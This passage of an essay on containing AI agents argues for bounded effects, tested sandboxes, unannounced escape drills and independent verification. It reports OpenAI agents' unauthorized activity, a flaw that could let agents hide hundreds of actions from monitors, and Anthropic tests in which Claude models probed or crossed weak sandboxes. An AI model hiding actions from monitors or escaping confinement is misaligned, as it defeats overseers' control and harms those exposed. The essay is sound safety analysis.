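The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In November OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone". It now combines containment with monitoring, evidence of alignment and access controls, and relies on containment most heavily during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment.

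Anthropic has measured how often models test a boundary they could cross. Its Siren evaluation gives them routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. A model that gets out lands in a second sandbox, disconnected from the real world. According to the company's summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models reached, tried to reach or looked outside in 21 to 32 percent of more than 1,700 scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2 percent or less. The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* relays Anthropic's caveat that these rates don't reflect real-world risk, because the scenarios make escape easy. It also reports that the safeguards led two models to complete about 9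 percent fewer tasks.

Clear rules are easy to write and evidently help. But 2 percent is a lot for a system that runs thousands of tasks a day, so operators still need containment that works when a model doesn't follow the rules.

There isn't enough public information to calculate how often confinement fails. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Nobody has published the number of runs without an incident, or a breakdown of incidents by severity. A trivial rule breach and an attack on another company may each count as one incident.

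This evidence also has little bearing on simpler generators. The agents in these incidents could run code or use other tools, and several were being tested on their hacking skills. OpenAI made a similar distinction after the July incident, when it paused model use in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The evolutionary programs that designed NASA's antenna had no such abilities, and neither does a protein-structure predictor that writes coordinates to a file. People who run systems like these can reasonably rely on ordinary precautions. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve fall somewhere in between because they run the programs they generate. Their owners should therefore check the sandbox again whenever they install a stronger model.

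### Is reversibility just another forecast?

A critic can object that the criterion still depends on prediction. People must know what an effect will be before they can say it is reversible, and with an open-ended system they don't. For example, when chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, the chemicals seemed unusually safe because they were neither flammable nor very toxic. Nobody was thinking about the upper atmosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chemicals could destroy ozone there, and the ozone layer will still take decades to recover. Anyone who had called the release of chlorofluorocarbons reversible in 1930 would have been making a bad forecast.

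The objection is correct about effects on open systems like the atmosphere. But some agents have limits that hold whatever they do and however much their skills improve, as the theorem machine did. A purchasing agent whose only way to pay is a prepaid card with 500 dollars on it can't spend 501. Engineers can limit a robot arm's force with a weak motor and fence off the area it can reach.

The reply works best for things that run out, such as money, fuel and kinetic energy. It works less well for information, because a short message can contain a password or a formula that its recipients can copy without limit, so a small leak can have the same effect as a large one. It's also harder to list all the ways information can travel, as OpenAI discovered when its attacking agents found channels that nobody had intended. Bounding effects therefore seems easier than predicting behavior for a machine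 in a cage, but not clearly easier for an agent on a computer network. The safest way to limit such an agent is to leave out a connection rather than guard it.

A mistaken bound is also easier to find than a mistaken forecast. Engineers can test a 500-dollar spending limit now by hiring someone to try to exceed it, but they have to wait until next year to check a forecast of what the agent will try to buy then.

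### A record of confinement worth relying on

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep frontier model training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that it hasn't said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI should specify them in advance, because a company under pressure to release a product can persuade itself that almost any record is good enough.

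The sandbox's test record should consist of serious escape attempts. Months without an attempt are weak evidence, as the long-running model demonstrated. The attackers should be at least as capable as the system the sandbox will hold, have as much time, and know how the sandbox works. Under the rule for clean test records, 62 independent attempts without a success would support, with 95 percent confidence, an escape probability below 1 in 21 per attempt, which was the break-even point in the example with a loss of 200 from failure. If an escape could cause a loss of a million against the same gain of 10, the probability would have to be below about 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean attempts. No laboratory could run that many serious attempts, and attempts by copies of one model would hardly be independent. A test record can therefore justify relying on the sandbox when an escape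 would be damaging but not catastrophic. When it would be catastrophic, people need a physical reason why the system can't get out, or they should keep whatever could cause the catastrophe out of its reach.

Operators should also rehearse their response. In unannounced drills, a harmless agent would cross the boundary, and an outside reviewer would time how long the staff take to notice it, stop it and restore everything it changed. The slowest drill matters more than the average, and if the kill switch fails in any drill, the operator's permission to run the system should be suspended. Outside groups such as METR and Redwood should verify each repair rather than take the company's word for it.

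The record should also expire when the system gains a stronger model, a new tool or a new outside connection, because the old attempts become less relevant and the attackers would have to start again. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made large-scale attacks on its own containment part of the safety cases for training, which goes some way towards this. If OpenAI also published the number of attempts, successes and total runs, along with the stopping times, outsiders could see whether escapes were getting rarer as the models got stronger. The second escape came about ten weeks after the first, so a few months without an escape would not yet be much of a record.
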